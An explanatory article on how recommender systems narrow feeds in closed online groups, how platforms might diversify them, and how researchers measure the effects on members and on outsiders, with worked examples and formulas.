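# Diversifying recommendations in closed online communities, and the effects on other communities

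## Closed groups, narrow recommendations and where a platform can intervene

A recommender system is software that picks and orders what a person sees on an online platform. A content recommender suggests items to view, such as posts or videos, and a people recommender suggests accounts to follow. Both work largely from past behaviour, so someone whose contacts all belong to one tight group tends to get more of that group's material. A group is a closed sub-network when its links and recommendations lead mostly to its own members. A de-homogenising intervention is a change to the recommender that gives those members more varied content or contacts. Such a change may or may not work on the members, and it can also affect everyone else on the platform, because outsiders write many of the posts that members would now see, compete for the same places in the feed and usually get their own recommendations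 from the same model.

### One user's day

Ruth, a hypothetical user, joined X to oppose a wind farm near her village. She follows 150 accounts, nearly all of them campaigners against wind power who also follow one another. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces how the September 2025 version of X's published code assembles the For You feed she sees.

The software first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts. Some come from accounts Ruth follows, and the rest come from strangers through about 35 sources that draw on models of users' interests and interactions. X also sorts some 20 million accounts into 145,000 interest communities and uses similarity scores based on those communities to find and rank posts. The strangers whose posts Ruth is most likely to see are therefore wind-farm opponents from other counties, so a stranger's post won't necessarily give her an outside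 view.

A ranking model then estimates how likely Ruth is to like each candidate, reply to it, repost it and so on, fifteen probabilities in all. The score is a weighted sum of these probabilities $p_k$, multiplied by several correction factors $f$:

$$\text{score} = (w_1p_1 + w_2p_2 + \dots + w_{15}p_{15}) \times f_1 \times f_2 \times \cdots$$

One factor lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, multiplying them by 0.75 by default. Suppose a post from a campaigner Ruth follows and one from a grid engineer she has never heard of both score 0.40 before this factor is applied. The campaigner's post stays at 0.40 and the engineer's drops to 0.30. To match the campaigner's post, the engineer's would need an initial score a third higher. X can override these defaults on the live service, and the release omits the weights X actually uses, so the example shows the direction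 of the effect but not its actual size.

Another factor spreads the top places over more authors, so Ruth gets posts from ten campaigners when she might otherwise have had ten posts from one. This is a modest case of re-ranking, which means reordering a finished list of recommendations to meet a second aim. Filters drop posts that are older than 48 hours or that she has already seen, and the software mixes the rest with advertisements and suggested accounts.

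Ruth then likes three posts about turbine noise, replies to one, and scrolls past the engineer's explanation of backup power. Stanford HAI's *Your For You algorithm disagrees with you*, an account of research on X by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, describes how the platform then measures engagement, uses it as a proxy for interest and serves more of the same. Ruth's three likes will therefore affect which posts become candidates for her feed tomorrow and how they are scored.

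Instagram's Explore page works in much the same order. According to Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system*, updated in June 2026, the software fetches up to 1,500 photos and videos, cuts them to 100 with a quick similarity model and ranks those with a heavier model. The candidates come from authors the user has engaged with, or resemble items the user has engaged with, so narrowing can begin before any ranking.

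### Cocoon, bubble and echo chamber

An information cocoon is the state of a user whose content has become narrow and repetitive, whatever the cause. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the metaphor in 2006. *Research on the formation mechanism of information cocoon* recounts that Sunstein attributed cocoons to people's own choices, because they attend only to what interests them and end up wrapped in it like a silkworm. A filter bubble is a narrowing that the recommender causes. The activist Eli Pariser coined that term around 2010. An echo chamber is a group in which people mostly meet opinions like their own.

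*Ideological Isolation in Online Social Networks*, a survey of computational work by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), defines filter bubbles and echo chambers by conditions that a program could check. In a filter bubble, an item's chance of appearing depends mainly on how close it is to the user's beliefs, and the items shown differ little from one another. In an echo chamber, the user's contacts all hold similar beliefs and the feed comes from those contacts.

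A user can be in an echo chamber, a cocoon or a filter bubble without being in all three. If Ruth's fellow campaigners also post about schools, football and recipes, she is in an echo chamber but hardly in a cocoon. Her neighbour Tom spends his evenings watching clock-repair videos that autoplay selects. He is in a cocoon, and also in a filter bubble if autoplay did the narrowing, but he is not in an echo chamber because there is no group or shared opinion. Irene watches the same videos because she subscribed to six clock-repair channels and views their posts newest first. She is in a cocoon but not a filter bubble, and a better recommender would not have prevented it.

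Researchers cannot tell what a person believes from any of these conditions. *Consensus or conflict?* (Sadiq and Shukla, 2026) reviewed 60 studies published between 2020 and 2025 and distinguished polarization, a divergence in attitudes, from narrow exposure. It found more direct evidence that recommenders shape what people see than that they polarize people. When judging any intervention, it therefore matters whether a researcher measured what users saw, what they chose to consume or what they came to think.

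### Topics and viewpoints

A feed can vary in its topics or in the viewpoints it offers on a topic. Suppose Ruth's feed holds twenty posts, sixteen attacking wind power and four about gardening. If the platform replaces eight of the sixteen with posts about football, cooking and local history, the number of topics rises from two to five, but every post about wind still comes from an opponent. If it instead replaces those eight with posts by the grid engineer and by a farmer who rents land to a turbine company, the feed still covers two topics, but Ruth sees both sides of the argument. A measure that counts topics would show an improvement from the first change and none from the second.

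Wang and colleagues use "tunnel vision" to describe an even narrower focus, on one aspect of a subject. If a feed showed supporters and opponents of wind power arguing only about bird deaths, it would include both viewpoints but leave out electricity prices, land and jobs.

Varying topics and varying viewpoints also require different data. Bekavac and Mayer found labels for both in X's code, where the company's language model Grok can assign a post to one of 32 topic categories and mark its political inclination as left, right or neutral, among other values. The released code uses both labels only for logging and metrics, and the annotation layer is off by default. Topics are easier to vary, because varying viewpoints would require something like the political label, with the errors and privacy problems of guessing people's politics. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* (2025), a study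 of news recommenders, reports that most researchers assess cocoons with only one or two indicators, which makes it easy to mistake a gain in one kind of variety for a gain in the other.

### How a group closes

Ruth, the campaigners she follows and the recommender all shape her feed. She chose to follow the campaigners and prefers their posts. They found one another because similar people tend to form links, which is called homophily. The recommender then uses the resulting clicks and links to predict what she wants.

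Any one of these can narrow a feed largely on its own. Wang and colleagues give the example of WeChat, where a user's feed consists mainly of friends' posts and the algorithm does little, so homophily alone can shut out other views. On Facebook, the large-scale evidence they cite suggests that users' choices and ranking both reduce cross-cutting content, meaning content from the other political side.

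Repetition makes the combination stronger than its parts. Suppose Ruth's feed holds four campaign posts for every other post, she is three times as likely to click on a campaign post, and the recommender sets tomorrow's mix to match today's clicks. The ratio triples each day, so after two days it has gone from 4:1 to 36:1, well beyond her 3:1 preference, and the campaign's share of her feed has risen from 80% to 97%. Real recommenders do not copy click shares this directly, but *Human-AI Coevolution (Abstract Reprint)* (2025) describes the same loop in general terms, with users' choices supplying the training data for models that in turn shape users' later preferences.

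Jinghua Piao and co-authors published the best-known mathematical treatment of this loop in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. They used behavioural records from a video service and from Microsoft News, and modelled how users and a recommender adapt to each other. Tsinghua University's *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?* describes the forces in the loop. Similarity matching, which offers people more of what they have already seen, narrows content, and positive feedback amplifies the effect. Negative feedback and random exploration by the user counteract this narrowing. Depending on the balance, the model settles into diversification, a partial cocoon or a deep cocoon. The transitions between these states are critical, meaning that a small shift in the balance can move the whole system into a different state. If platforms behave like the model, a weak intervention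 might have no visible effect until it is strengthened past a threshold.

Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua team reaches milestone in complex socio-technical system* reports that more than 57% of active users had lower information entropy, a measure of how evenly a user's content spreads over categories, after a year. This empirical result is less striking than it first sounds, because it includes declines of any size, and about half of users would show a decline if their habits merely varied at random from year to year. The university's two accounts also differ on the scale of the data (over 500 million records in one, 570 million users in the other) and on what a cocoon is. One distinguishes cocoons from echo chambers, while the other describes cocoons as gatherings of like-minded people whose opinions grow extreme.

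Negative feedback doesn't always widen a feed either, and it can close the group further. The university's example is a thumbs-down on content the user would normally approve of, but Ruth is more likely to press the button on the engineer's posts. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, "Not interested" removes that author from her recommendations and pushes similar content down.

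Few studies test the full loop directly. Sadiq and Shukla found such tests in only some of their 60 studies; the others examined single links in the chain or discussed feedback as an idea. The narrowing forces in Piao's model are plausible and each has some support, but how fast they close a real group is not yet known.

### Where a platform can step in

Each step of Ruth's day offers a place to intervene. The places differ in what they can achieve and in whom they touch.

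| Point of intervention | What the platform changes | In Ruth's case | Who gets the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate pool | Which posts enter the running | Fetch posts on energy from communities she has no links to | Everyone, if the general fetching rule changes; only the closed group, if the platform adds sources for its members |
| Training objective | Which outcomes count as success when the model trains | Count variety as well as likes and replies | Normally everyone the model serves |
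| Re-ranking | The order of the finished list | Keep two of the top ten places for non-campaigners | Everyone or only the closed group, as the platform chooses |
| Suggested accounts | Whom the people recommender proposes | Propose the grid engineer | Users who see the new suggestions; each accepted one also gives an outsider a new follower |
| User controls | Buttons and settings | Let her ask for more on other subjects | Anyone may use them, but they act only on those who do |

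Re-ranking is the easiest of these to try because it doesn't change the model, but it can only promote what the candidate stage has fetched. Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system* covers a part of Instagram that starts from posts by accounts the user follows. If Ruth had the same contacts there, reordering those posts could not show her the engineer. The newest-first view of followed accounts, a popular user control, has the same limit. It removes all posts recommended from strangers along with personalised ranking, so a member of a closed sub-network may see fewer outside posts than before.

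To change recommendations for only the closed group, a platform must know who belongs to it. X's map of communities shows that large platforms already compute something close, although a community of people with a strong interest in wind power could include both supporters and opponents. X can also run different settings for different experiment groups, so a targeted change is technically possible. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* lists several community recommendation algorithms that take echo chambers into account.

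Newer systems blur some of these boundaries. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) presents a single generative model in place of the usual chain of stages, and *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes a model whose candidate generator and ranking module share one encoding of the user's history. PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports that the code X released in January 2026 also moves in this direction, replacing hand-made features with predictions from a Grok-based model. An engineer can change a hand-set factor of 0.75 in a minute, but changing a preference held in learned weights requires retraining, which usually affects everyone. A platform can still re-rank when a separate model selects from the generative model's output. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* that generative models most often pass hundreds of candidates to a separate ranker, and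 that even OneRec does better when another model selects from its output.

### How outsiders feel the effects

An intervention aimed at Ruth's group can also affect people it doesn't target, most plainly by changing how many views they get. Suppose a group has 10,000 members who each see 100 posts a day, and the platform gives ten of those places to outsiders. That moves 100,000 views a day away from the group's own authors. A hundred outside authors could gain a thousand views each, but the engineer gains nothing if the recommender picks the same five celebrities every time. Outsiders can also lose views under a rule that mixes communities for everyone, because campaigners' posts then take places in other people's feeds from the authors who used to fill them.

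Once the engineer's post appears in front of Ruth and her friends, they can reply with questions or abuse, and the engineer's regular readers will see those replies. Ranking by engagement can amplify either. Bekavac and Mayer recount that a document accompanying X's 2023 code gave a reply 27 times the weight of a like. Angry replies count too, so with weights like those, a post predicted to provoke Ruth's group would rise in their feeds for that reason. X does not publish the weights it uses now.

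The change can also affect outsiders who never meet a campaigner, because the recommender pools everyone's behaviour. Meta's *Explaining ranking* states that a post will appear higher in a person's feed if many people have reacted well to it or to similar content, and lower if they reacted badly. If Ruth's group marks the engineer's posts "Not interested", those posts may rank lower for villagers who would have liked to read them.

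Chen and colleagues show that what a recommender learns from one user can affect its recommendations to similar users. They trained a recommender on five sets of shopping records by letting it propose sixteen items per user, rewarding the one the user chose next and penalising the rest. Many penalised items were plausible choices, and their scores also fell for other users with similar histories, including some who did choose the item next. On the office-supplies data, the share of test users whose next item was in the model's top 500 fell from 52.8% to 47.7%. Removing the penalties eliminated this loss, but also the accuracy that training had gained at the top of the list. The experiment concerned accuracy and included no diversity intervention, so it shows how the effects of one could spread to other users, but not how large they would be. A model trained on the reactions of Ruth's group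 would change its recommendations to similar users in the same way, including any whom an experimenter had set aside as an untreated comparison.

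## How effects inside and outside a group are measured

The same change to a recommender can seem to succeed by one measure and to have no effect by another. For example, on a hypothetical platform with 1,000 users, 100 belong to a closed group and the other 900 are outsiders. Everyone gets 10 recommendations a day, nine from authors in their own group and one from an author in the other. The platform then changes only the closed group's recommendations, so that each member gets six from the group and four from outsiders.

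### Variety in one person's feed

Exposure entropy measures how evenly a user's recommendations spread over a set of categories, which may be topics, sources or viewpoints. If there are $K$ categories and $p_k$ is the share of recommendations in category $k$, then

$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

Entropy is 0 when everything comes from one category and reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all $K$ categories have equal shares. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Dividing by $\ln K$ gives a score between 0 and 1. On the invented platform, the two groups can serve as the categories. A member's entropy is 0.325 nats before the intervention and 0.673 after, close to the maximum of 0.693.

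An outsider's entropy is also 0.325, even though outsiders are not closed off. They make up 90% of the platform, so if everyone posts equally often, a recommender that picked posts at random would fill 90% of every feed with outsiders' posts, which is exactly the share in outsiders' feeds. Members of the closed group see their own group's posts nine times as often as they would by chance before the intervention, and still six times as often after it. Both groups start with the same entropy because the measure doesn't account for group size.

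The result also depends on how finely a researcher draws the categories. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) cites earlier work on a "deep filter bubble", in which variety across broad categories hides narrowing within them. For example, a feed split equally between sport, music, news and cooking has a category entropy of $\ln 4$, or 1.386 nats, and this doesn't change even if every sports item becomes about one football club.

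Researchers can apply the same formula to clicks to measure what people choose to consume. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* adds a click repeat rate, the share of a user's simulated clicks that fall in categories the user has clicked on before. The rate runs from 0 to 1, and two of the news recommenders tested on Microsoft News data scored 0.98. With only 20 categories, almost any click counts as a repeat, so the rate can hardly rise further if the cocoon deepens.

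The cross-cutting ratio covers political content only. It is the number of cross-cutting posts a user sees, $C_i$, divided by all the posts that user sees, $T_i$:

$$\text{cross-cutting ratio} = \frac{C_i}{T_i}$$

The share of posts that come from the opposing side runs from 0 to 1, and it depends heavily on whether the denominator includes all posts or only political ones. If a user sees 90 non-political posts, eight political posts from their own side and two from the other, opposing posts make up 2% of all posts but 20% of political posts. If the platform then replaces four of the like-minded posts with football, the first figure stays at 2% and the second rises to 33%, although the user still sees only two opposing posts.

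The ratio also depends on political labels. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, an analysis of US adults on Facebook in 2020, used an internal classifier that scores each user from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning). Users above 0.5 count as conservative and everyone else as liberal, so users at 0.49 and 0.51 get different labels. A Page's score is the average score of the people who follow it or share its content. This score describes the Page's audience, so a particular post may lean another way.

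Neither measure shows how much variety was available to begin with. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) studied 10.1 million US users and also examined how much cross-cutting content their friends with different politics could expose them to.

### Separation between groups

Other measures describe a whole network of users and links. The neighbour correlation index (NCI) measures whether people hold opinions similar to those of the accounts they follow. Cinus, Minici and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization*, introduced it for simulations in which every user $u$ has a known opinion $o_u$ between 0 and 1. If $N(u)$ is the set of accounts $u$ follows, then

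$$\text{NCI} = \rho\left(o_u,\ \frac{1}{|N(u)|}\sum_{v \in N(u)} o_v\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation across all users. The index runs from −1, when people follow accounts with opposite opinions, to 1, when opinions match perfectly.

NCI is a correlation, so it does not depend on how far apart the opinions are. If one camp holds opinion 0.1, another holds 0.9, and people follow only their own camp, NCI is 1. If the camps move to 0.45 and 0.55, NCI is still 1, although they now almost agree. Researchers also cannot compute NCI inside a group whose members all hold the same opinion, because a correlation needs variation. Another problem is that on a live platform, researchers have to infer opinions from posts or likes.

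NCI looks only at direct neighbours, whereas random walk controversy (RWC) follows longer paths. Garimella, De Francisci Morales and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying Controversy on Social Media*, divide a network into two sides, $X$ and $Y$. A walker starts at a random user on a randomly chosen side and moves from link to link until it reaches one of the best-connected users on either side. $P_{AB}$ is the probability that a walk started on side $A$, given that it ended on side $B$. Then

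$$\text{RWC} = P_{XX}P_{YY} - P_{XY}P_{YX}$$

The score ranges from −1 to 1. It is close to 1 when walks rarely cross between the sides and close to 0 when crossing is about as likely as staying.

Wang and colleagues write the same formula but define $P_{AB}$ as the probability that a walk from $A$ ends in $B$. Under this definition, the invented platform's feed shares can be used as the walk probabilities, so RWC is $0.9 \times 0.9 - 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.80$ before the intervention and $0.6 \times 0.9 - 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.50$ after it. With the same shares, the conditional version used by Garimella and colleagues falls from 0.80 to 0.55, so RWC values from different papers may not be comparable.

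The outsiders' feeds have not changed, but the fall in RWC to 0.50 looks like a change in the whole network. With start-to-end probabilities, the formula simplifies to $P_{XX} + P_{YY} - 1$, which gives the same result if the two groups are swapped. If the outsiders' own-group share had fallen to 60% and the members' had stayed at 90%, RWC would also have been 0.50, but the platform would have changed 2,700 recommendations a day instead of 300.

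RWC can also be high where there is no real division. Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021), in *Separating Polarization from Noise*, rewired Twitter networks at random while keeping each user's number of links. A network about a 2015 British election debate scored 0.57, and its shuffled versions averaged 0.27. The network for a Finnish hashtag scored 0.68, and its shuffled versions scored 0.74. All eight measures they tested, including modularity, gave high scores to random networks.

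Part of the reason is that an algorithm usually chooses the two sides by looking for a split with few links across it, and it can find one even when the links are random. Preti, Riondato and colleagues (2025), in *DSP*, point out another cause, which is specific to RWC. A walk that starts at one of the best-connected users ends immediately, so it counts as staying on its own side. They propose a measure that treats every user as a possible source. It ranges from about −0.5 to 0.5, averages close to 0 on random networks, and identified polarized networks in Finnish Twitter data about as well as RWC did.

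Salloum and colleagues correct each polarization score against shuffled versions of the same network, which improved the classification of 203 networks by 38% to 220%, depending on the measure. Preti and colleagues found that such corrections often made scores less accurate on simple networks where the correct score is known. With or without correction, a drop in random walk controversy (RWC) after an intervention is weak evidence of lower polarization if the intervention also changed the number of links, because that number also affects the scores. Researchers can remove one source of error by fixing who belongs to which group before the intervention starts.

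Modularity compares the links inside groups with the number that chance would produce:

$$Q = \sum_{c}\left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of links in the network and $L_c$ is the number inside group $c$, so the first term is the share of all links that fall inside that group. $d_c$ is the sum of its members' link counts, and the squared term is the share of links that would fall inside the group by chance. $Q$ ranges from −0.5 to 1. Subtracting the squared term gives modularity a baseline, which entropy lacks. When Preti and colleagues assigned people at random to groups of 90% and 10%, average modularity was 0. A score that only compared links inside and between groups averaged 0.64, solely because the groups were unequal in size.

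The weakness of modularity matters most for small closed groups. Fortunato and Barthélemy showed in *Resolution limit in community detection* that searching for the grouping with the highest modularity can miss small groups even when their boundaries are unmistakable. According to *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015), the search cannot resolve a group with fewer than $\sqrt{|E|/2}$ internal links in a network with $|E|$ links. On a platform with 200 million links, the threshold is 10,000. A hundred people who are all connected to one another have only 4,950 links between them, so the search would merge them into a larger group.

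Community openness is the average, over $C$ communities, of the balance between outward and inward links:

$$\bar{O} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{E^{\text{out}}_c - E^{\text{in}}_c}{E^{\text{out}}_c + E^{\text{in}}_c}$$

One measure compares the links that leave a community with those that stay inside it. It runs from −1, when every link stays inside, to 1, when every link leads out. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* calculates it from links between readers and news items, and finds the communities with an algorithm that raises modularity. Such algorithms can merge small groups into larger ones, which can affect the paper's scores.

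The average also gives every community the same weight, whatever its size. On the invented platform, if each group's recommendations count as its links, openness rises from −0.8 to −0.2 for the closed group and stays at −0.8 for the outsiders, so the average rises from −0.8 to −0.5. Weighted by the number of people in each group, it would rise only to −0.74. *Mixing patterns in networks* describes an extreme case of this problem with a related measure. In a network of 202 people, 99% of whom mixed at random, a score that weighted each type of person equally indicated very strong segregation because of one tiny group.

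### Whether a user can leave

Tom's feed of clock-repair videos may be narrow because the recommender confines him or because he watches nothing else. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, designed Bubble Escape Potential (BEP) to separate these causes. It compares two simulated versions of each user, one who deliberately tries unfamiliar items and one who relies on the recommender and sticks to familiar tastes. Let $D_{u,t}$ be the number of distinct categories that user $u$ sees in round $t$ when trying to leave, and $D'_{u,t}$ the number when not trying. Over $T$ rounds,

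$$\text{BEP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\sum_u D_{u,t}}{\sum_u D'_{u,t}}$$

If Tom sees 12 categories when he tries and 9 when he doesn't, his ratio is 1.33. The ratio has no fixed upper limit. Feng and colleagues expect it to be at least 1, and take lower values to mean a more severe filter bubble.

In the main test, a language model simulated 200 users with tastes drawn from real film ratings, and the recommender retrained after each of eight rounds. A recommender that used the order of past viewing scored 1.24, while one that picked films at random scored 1.35. The 1.35 is puzzling because a random recommender's choices do not depend on what users do, so trying to leave should make no difference. The likely explanation is that the simulation also set the users who were trying to leave to the highest level of activity. If they looked at more pages, they would see more categories under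 any recommender. In that case, the 1.24 should be compared with the random recommender's 1.35, not with 1.

The scores also depend on how hard the simulated users are told to try. With milder instructions, the two recommenders scored 1.05 and 1.20. The measure counts only whether a category appears, so one cookery video among a hundred clock-repair videos adds as much to the score as fifty would.

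BEP is a poor measure of an intervention that gives everyone more variety. If the category counts for Tom's two versions rise from 12 and 9 to 16 and 12, the ratio stays at 1.33. Feng and colleagues present this as a strength, since it means general diversification isn't mistaken for an easier escape from the bubble. But if each version instead gains three categories, the ratio falls to 1.25 and the bubble appears to get worse. This may help explain one of their odder results, that replacing up to 30% of a list with random films slightly lowered BEP. They suggest that a little randomness may reinforce personalisation.

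*PersonaAct* (2026) applies the idea to live video platforms, using software agents that imitate real users. It distinguishes a bubble's breadth (how many kinds of content a user gets) from its depth (how hard it is to get out). When agents on the Chinese video site Bilibili changed their behaviour partway through, some of the old categories remained in their feeds. The reported escape potential was 0.34, apparently on a different scale from the ratio above, so the two studies' numbers are not comparable.

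### The effect on outsiders

None of these measures isolates an intervention's effect on people it does not target. Suppose the invented platform's recommender retrains on the closed group's new behaviour and then gives that group's posts a further 2% of the outsiders' recommendations. The outsiders get 9,000 recommendations a day in total, so this adds 180 exposures, and the average outsider now sees 1.2 posts a day from the closed group instead of 1.

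That difference of 0.2 is the spillover. For any outcome $Y$,

$$\text{spillover} = E[Y_{\text{outsiders}} \mid \text{only the closed group treated}] - E[Y_{\text{outsiders}} \mid \text{nobody treated}]$$

where $E$ means the average. The outcome can be something outsiders see, choose or think, and each has its own spillover.

The effect on the treated is the closed group's average outcome when only that group gets the intervention, minus its average outcome when nobody does. If members go from seeing one post a day from the other group to seeing four, the effect is three posts a day. This includes any effects that members have on one another, for example when a member's friends see different posts and then share different things with her. Huber (2026), in *Doubly robust estimation of direct and spillover effects using multiple pre-treatment periods*, shows that separating these indirect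 effects from the direct one requires the strong assumption that treated and untreated people with the same exposure and the same recorded characteristics react alike on average. That is hard to believe when the treated group is chosen for being unusually closed.

The effect of a full rollout is the difference between a platform where everyone gets the intervention and one where nobody does. If everyone's own-group share fell to 60%, the 900 outsiders would each see four posts a day from the closed group. Posts by its 100 members would have to fill 3,600 places in the outsiders' recommendations each day, up from 900 at the start. A targeted test, in which they filled 1,080, could not show whether the members had enough posts worth recommending for a full rollout.

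Many experiments compare treated with untreated people. Here the difference would be $4 - 1.2 = 2.8$, which is the effect on the treated minus the spillover, and measures neither on its own. Huber shows that the difference can even have the wrong sign. Suppose an intervention lowers satisfaction by one point in the closed group and by two points outside it. If both groups started at the same level, members would end up one point above outsiders, and the intervention would look beneficial even though it made everyone less satisfied.

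Huber instead predicts each group's outcome from its own past. With two earlier periods and a straight-line trend, the forecast is twice the latest value minus the one before. If outsiders saw 1.0 posts a day from the closed group in both earlier weeks and 1.2 in the week of the change, the forecast is 1.0 and the estimated spillover is 0.2. If the earlier values were 0.8 and then 1.0, the forecast is 1.2 and the estimated spillover is zero. The method needs no unaffected comparison group, but anything else that changed in the same week would count as part of the effect.

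Researchers also define the spillover effect over different people. *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* (2026) averages it over only the untreated people the intervention reached. If all 180 extra posts went to 90 outsiders, that average would be 2, compared with 0.2 across all outsiders. *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) defines the corresponding "indirect effect" by comparing untreated people in the same group when different shares of that group get the treatment. A group here is a self-contained population, so the closed group and the outsiders would together make up one group.

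Whether a spillover is positive or negative can depend on whether outsiders are counted as readers or as authors. Outsiders see 180 more posts from the closed group as readers. Their own posts gain 300 views a day in members' feeds and lose 180 in other outsiders' feeds, a net gain of 120.

The invented platform's results look like this by group, using start-to-end probabilities for RWC:

| | Before | After the intervention | After retraining |
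|---|---|---|---|
| Members' own-group share | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Outsiders' own-group share | 90% | 90% | 88% |
| Members' entropy (nats) | 0.325 | 0.673 | 0.673 |
| Outsiders' entropy (nats) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.367 |
| RWC, whole network | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Average community openness | −0.80 | −0.50 | −0.48 |

After retraining, the spillover lowers RWC from 0.50 to 0.48, which counts as a further improvement whether or not the outsiders wanted the extra posts. Community openness doesn't independently confirm the improvement, because with two groups and these shares it is RWC with the sign reversed. Other scores can have the same problem. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) shows five networks of 40 people that all have an overall mixing score of zero, but whose patterns differ considerably from one part of the network to another.

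A study has to report results separately for the closed group and for outsiders. *Distributionally-Informed Recommender System Evaluation* (2023) argues that researchers should also report how benefits are distributed within each group. Among 900 outsiders, an average of 0.2 extra posts a day could mean that one in five sees one more post a day, or that twenty see nine more each and the rest see no change.

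## Tests on recorded data: re-ranking and retraining by community

Researchers can test a method for diversifying recommendations offline. They run the changed recommender on a platform's records of what people clicked, then score the lists it produces without showing them to users. Such tests need few resources and harm nobody, so researchers can compare many methods and settings. Their main weakness is that the clicks come from people who were using the old recommender.

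### Scoring a list against past clicks

Suppose Ruth clicked on 100 posts last year. A researcher trains the changed recommender on 70 of them, uses 10 to choose its settings and hides the other 20. The recommender then lists ten posts for her. If four of those are among the hidden 20, its precision is 40% (four of the ten it listed) and its recall is 20% (four of the 20 it could have found). Another common score, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), gives more credit for hidden posts listed near the top. A hidden post in first place counts as 1 and one in third place as 0.5, and the researcher divides the total by the highest total possible. The researcher also measures the diversity of the same ten posts, using a score such as entropy.

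A more diverse list usually scores lower on accuracy, partly because of how the test works. Ruth was unlikely to click on posts that the old recommender never showed her. If the changed recommender lists the grid engineer's post, which she never clicked on, the test counts it as a miss, even if she would have read it with interest.

Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection*, measured how much this skews the results. They used an algorithm to sort users and items into communities based on who had interacted with what. In data from Gowalla, a former location-sharing service, 80.9% of the hidden items belonged to the user's own community. A recommender that rarely suggests items from outside that community therefore starts with a large advantage.

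### Re-ranking one position at a time

A community re-ranker fills the list from the top, and at each position it adds the item with the best mix of relevance and coverage of communities that have few places so far. *Understanding the Information Cocoon* uses this adjusted score:

$$\hat{s}_i = s_i + \gamma\left(1 - \frac{n_{c(i)}}{|R|}\right)$$

Here $s_i$ is the relevance of item $i$, $R$ is the current list, $|R|$ is its length and $n_{c(i)}$ is the number of items in $R$ from the same community as $i$. The weight $\gamma$ sets how much coverage matters. An item from a community with no items in the list gets the full bonus $\gamma$, and an item from a community that fills the whole list gets no bonus.

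Suppose five posts compete for the top three places in Ruth's feed. Posts A, B and C come from campaigners, D from the grid engineer and E from the farmer, and the engineer and the farmer belong to different communities. Post A goes first because it is the most relevant and the list is still empty. The remaining posts then have these adjusted scores, with the winner at each position in bold:

| Post | Relevance | 2nd place, γ = 0.2 | 3rd place, γ = 0.2 | 2nd place, γ = 0.8 | 3rd place, γ = 0.8 |
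|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (campaign) | 0.90 | placed | placed | placed | placed |
| B (campaign) | 0.85 | **0.85** | placed | 0.85 | 1.25 |
| C (campaign) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| D (engineer) | 0.62 | 0.82 | **0.82** | **1.42** | placed |
| E (farmer) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.30 | **1.30** |

With the low weight, B still beats the engineer's post to second place, but the engineer's post narrowly beats C to third. With the high weight, the engineer's post comes second. Campaigners then hold half the list, so B and C get only half the bonus, and the farmer's post beats them to third place.

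Ranking by relevance alone would give Ruth A, B and C, all from one community, with a total predicted relevance of 2.55. The low weight gives her A, B and D, which come from two communities and total 2.37, or 7% less. The high weight gives her A, D and E, which come from three communities and total 2.02, or 21% less. This is the accuracy-diversity trade-off, and $\gamma$ determines how much predicted relevance the platform gives up for diversity.

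The bonus does not depend on a post's content. A post from a football community would get the same bonus as one from the engineer's community, and so would a post from a separate community of people who also oppose wind farms.

The best-known re-ranker of this kind is Maximal Marginal Relevance (MMR), which compares items with one another instead of counting communities. As Gao, Shen and colleagues explain in *Mitigating the Filter Bubble while Maintaining Relevance*, it repeatedly adds the item with the highest value of

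$$\lambda \times \text{relevance to the user} - (1-\lambda) \times \text{similarity to items already chosen}$$

A lower $\lambda$ gives more variety. MMR compares every remaining candidate with the items already on the list, so its running time grows with the square of the list's length.

### Five strategies for news

*Understanding the Information Cocoon* tested community re-ranking alongside four other strategies on two news datasets. The larger, from Microsoft News, had a million users and 24 million recorded interactions. The smaller, Adressa, covered a week of reading on a Norwegian newspaper's website. The researchers first ran seven news recommenders over repeated rounds with simulated clicks, and most came to recommend a narrower range of news. Of the rounds they analysed in detail, variety fell fastest in the first ten.

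On Microsoft News, the narrowest recommender (NAML) ended with 4.6 topic categories in its top 20 articles, and the broadest (DKN) with 7.4. NAML models headlines, article text and categories separately, which lets it follow a reader's known interests closely. DKN also uses a knowledge graph, a database of how people, places and subjects relate, so it can link articles that have no readers in common.

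The researchers then added each strategy to a recommender. The baseline scores are those of NRMS, a model that learns from headlines and reading histories. On Microsoft News the strategies changed its scores as follows:

| Strategy | How it works | Category entropy | Community openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | Occasionally picks a candidate at random | +11% | +23% |
| Content diversity regularisation | Penalises the model in training for listing similar articles together | +5% | +5% |
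| Long-term attention | Keeps the model's attention to recent clicks close to its attention to older interests | 0% | +11% |
| Community-coverage re-ranking | Adds the bonus described above | +37% | +27% |
| Community penalty | Reduces an item's score in proportion to its community's share of the list | +1% | +10% |

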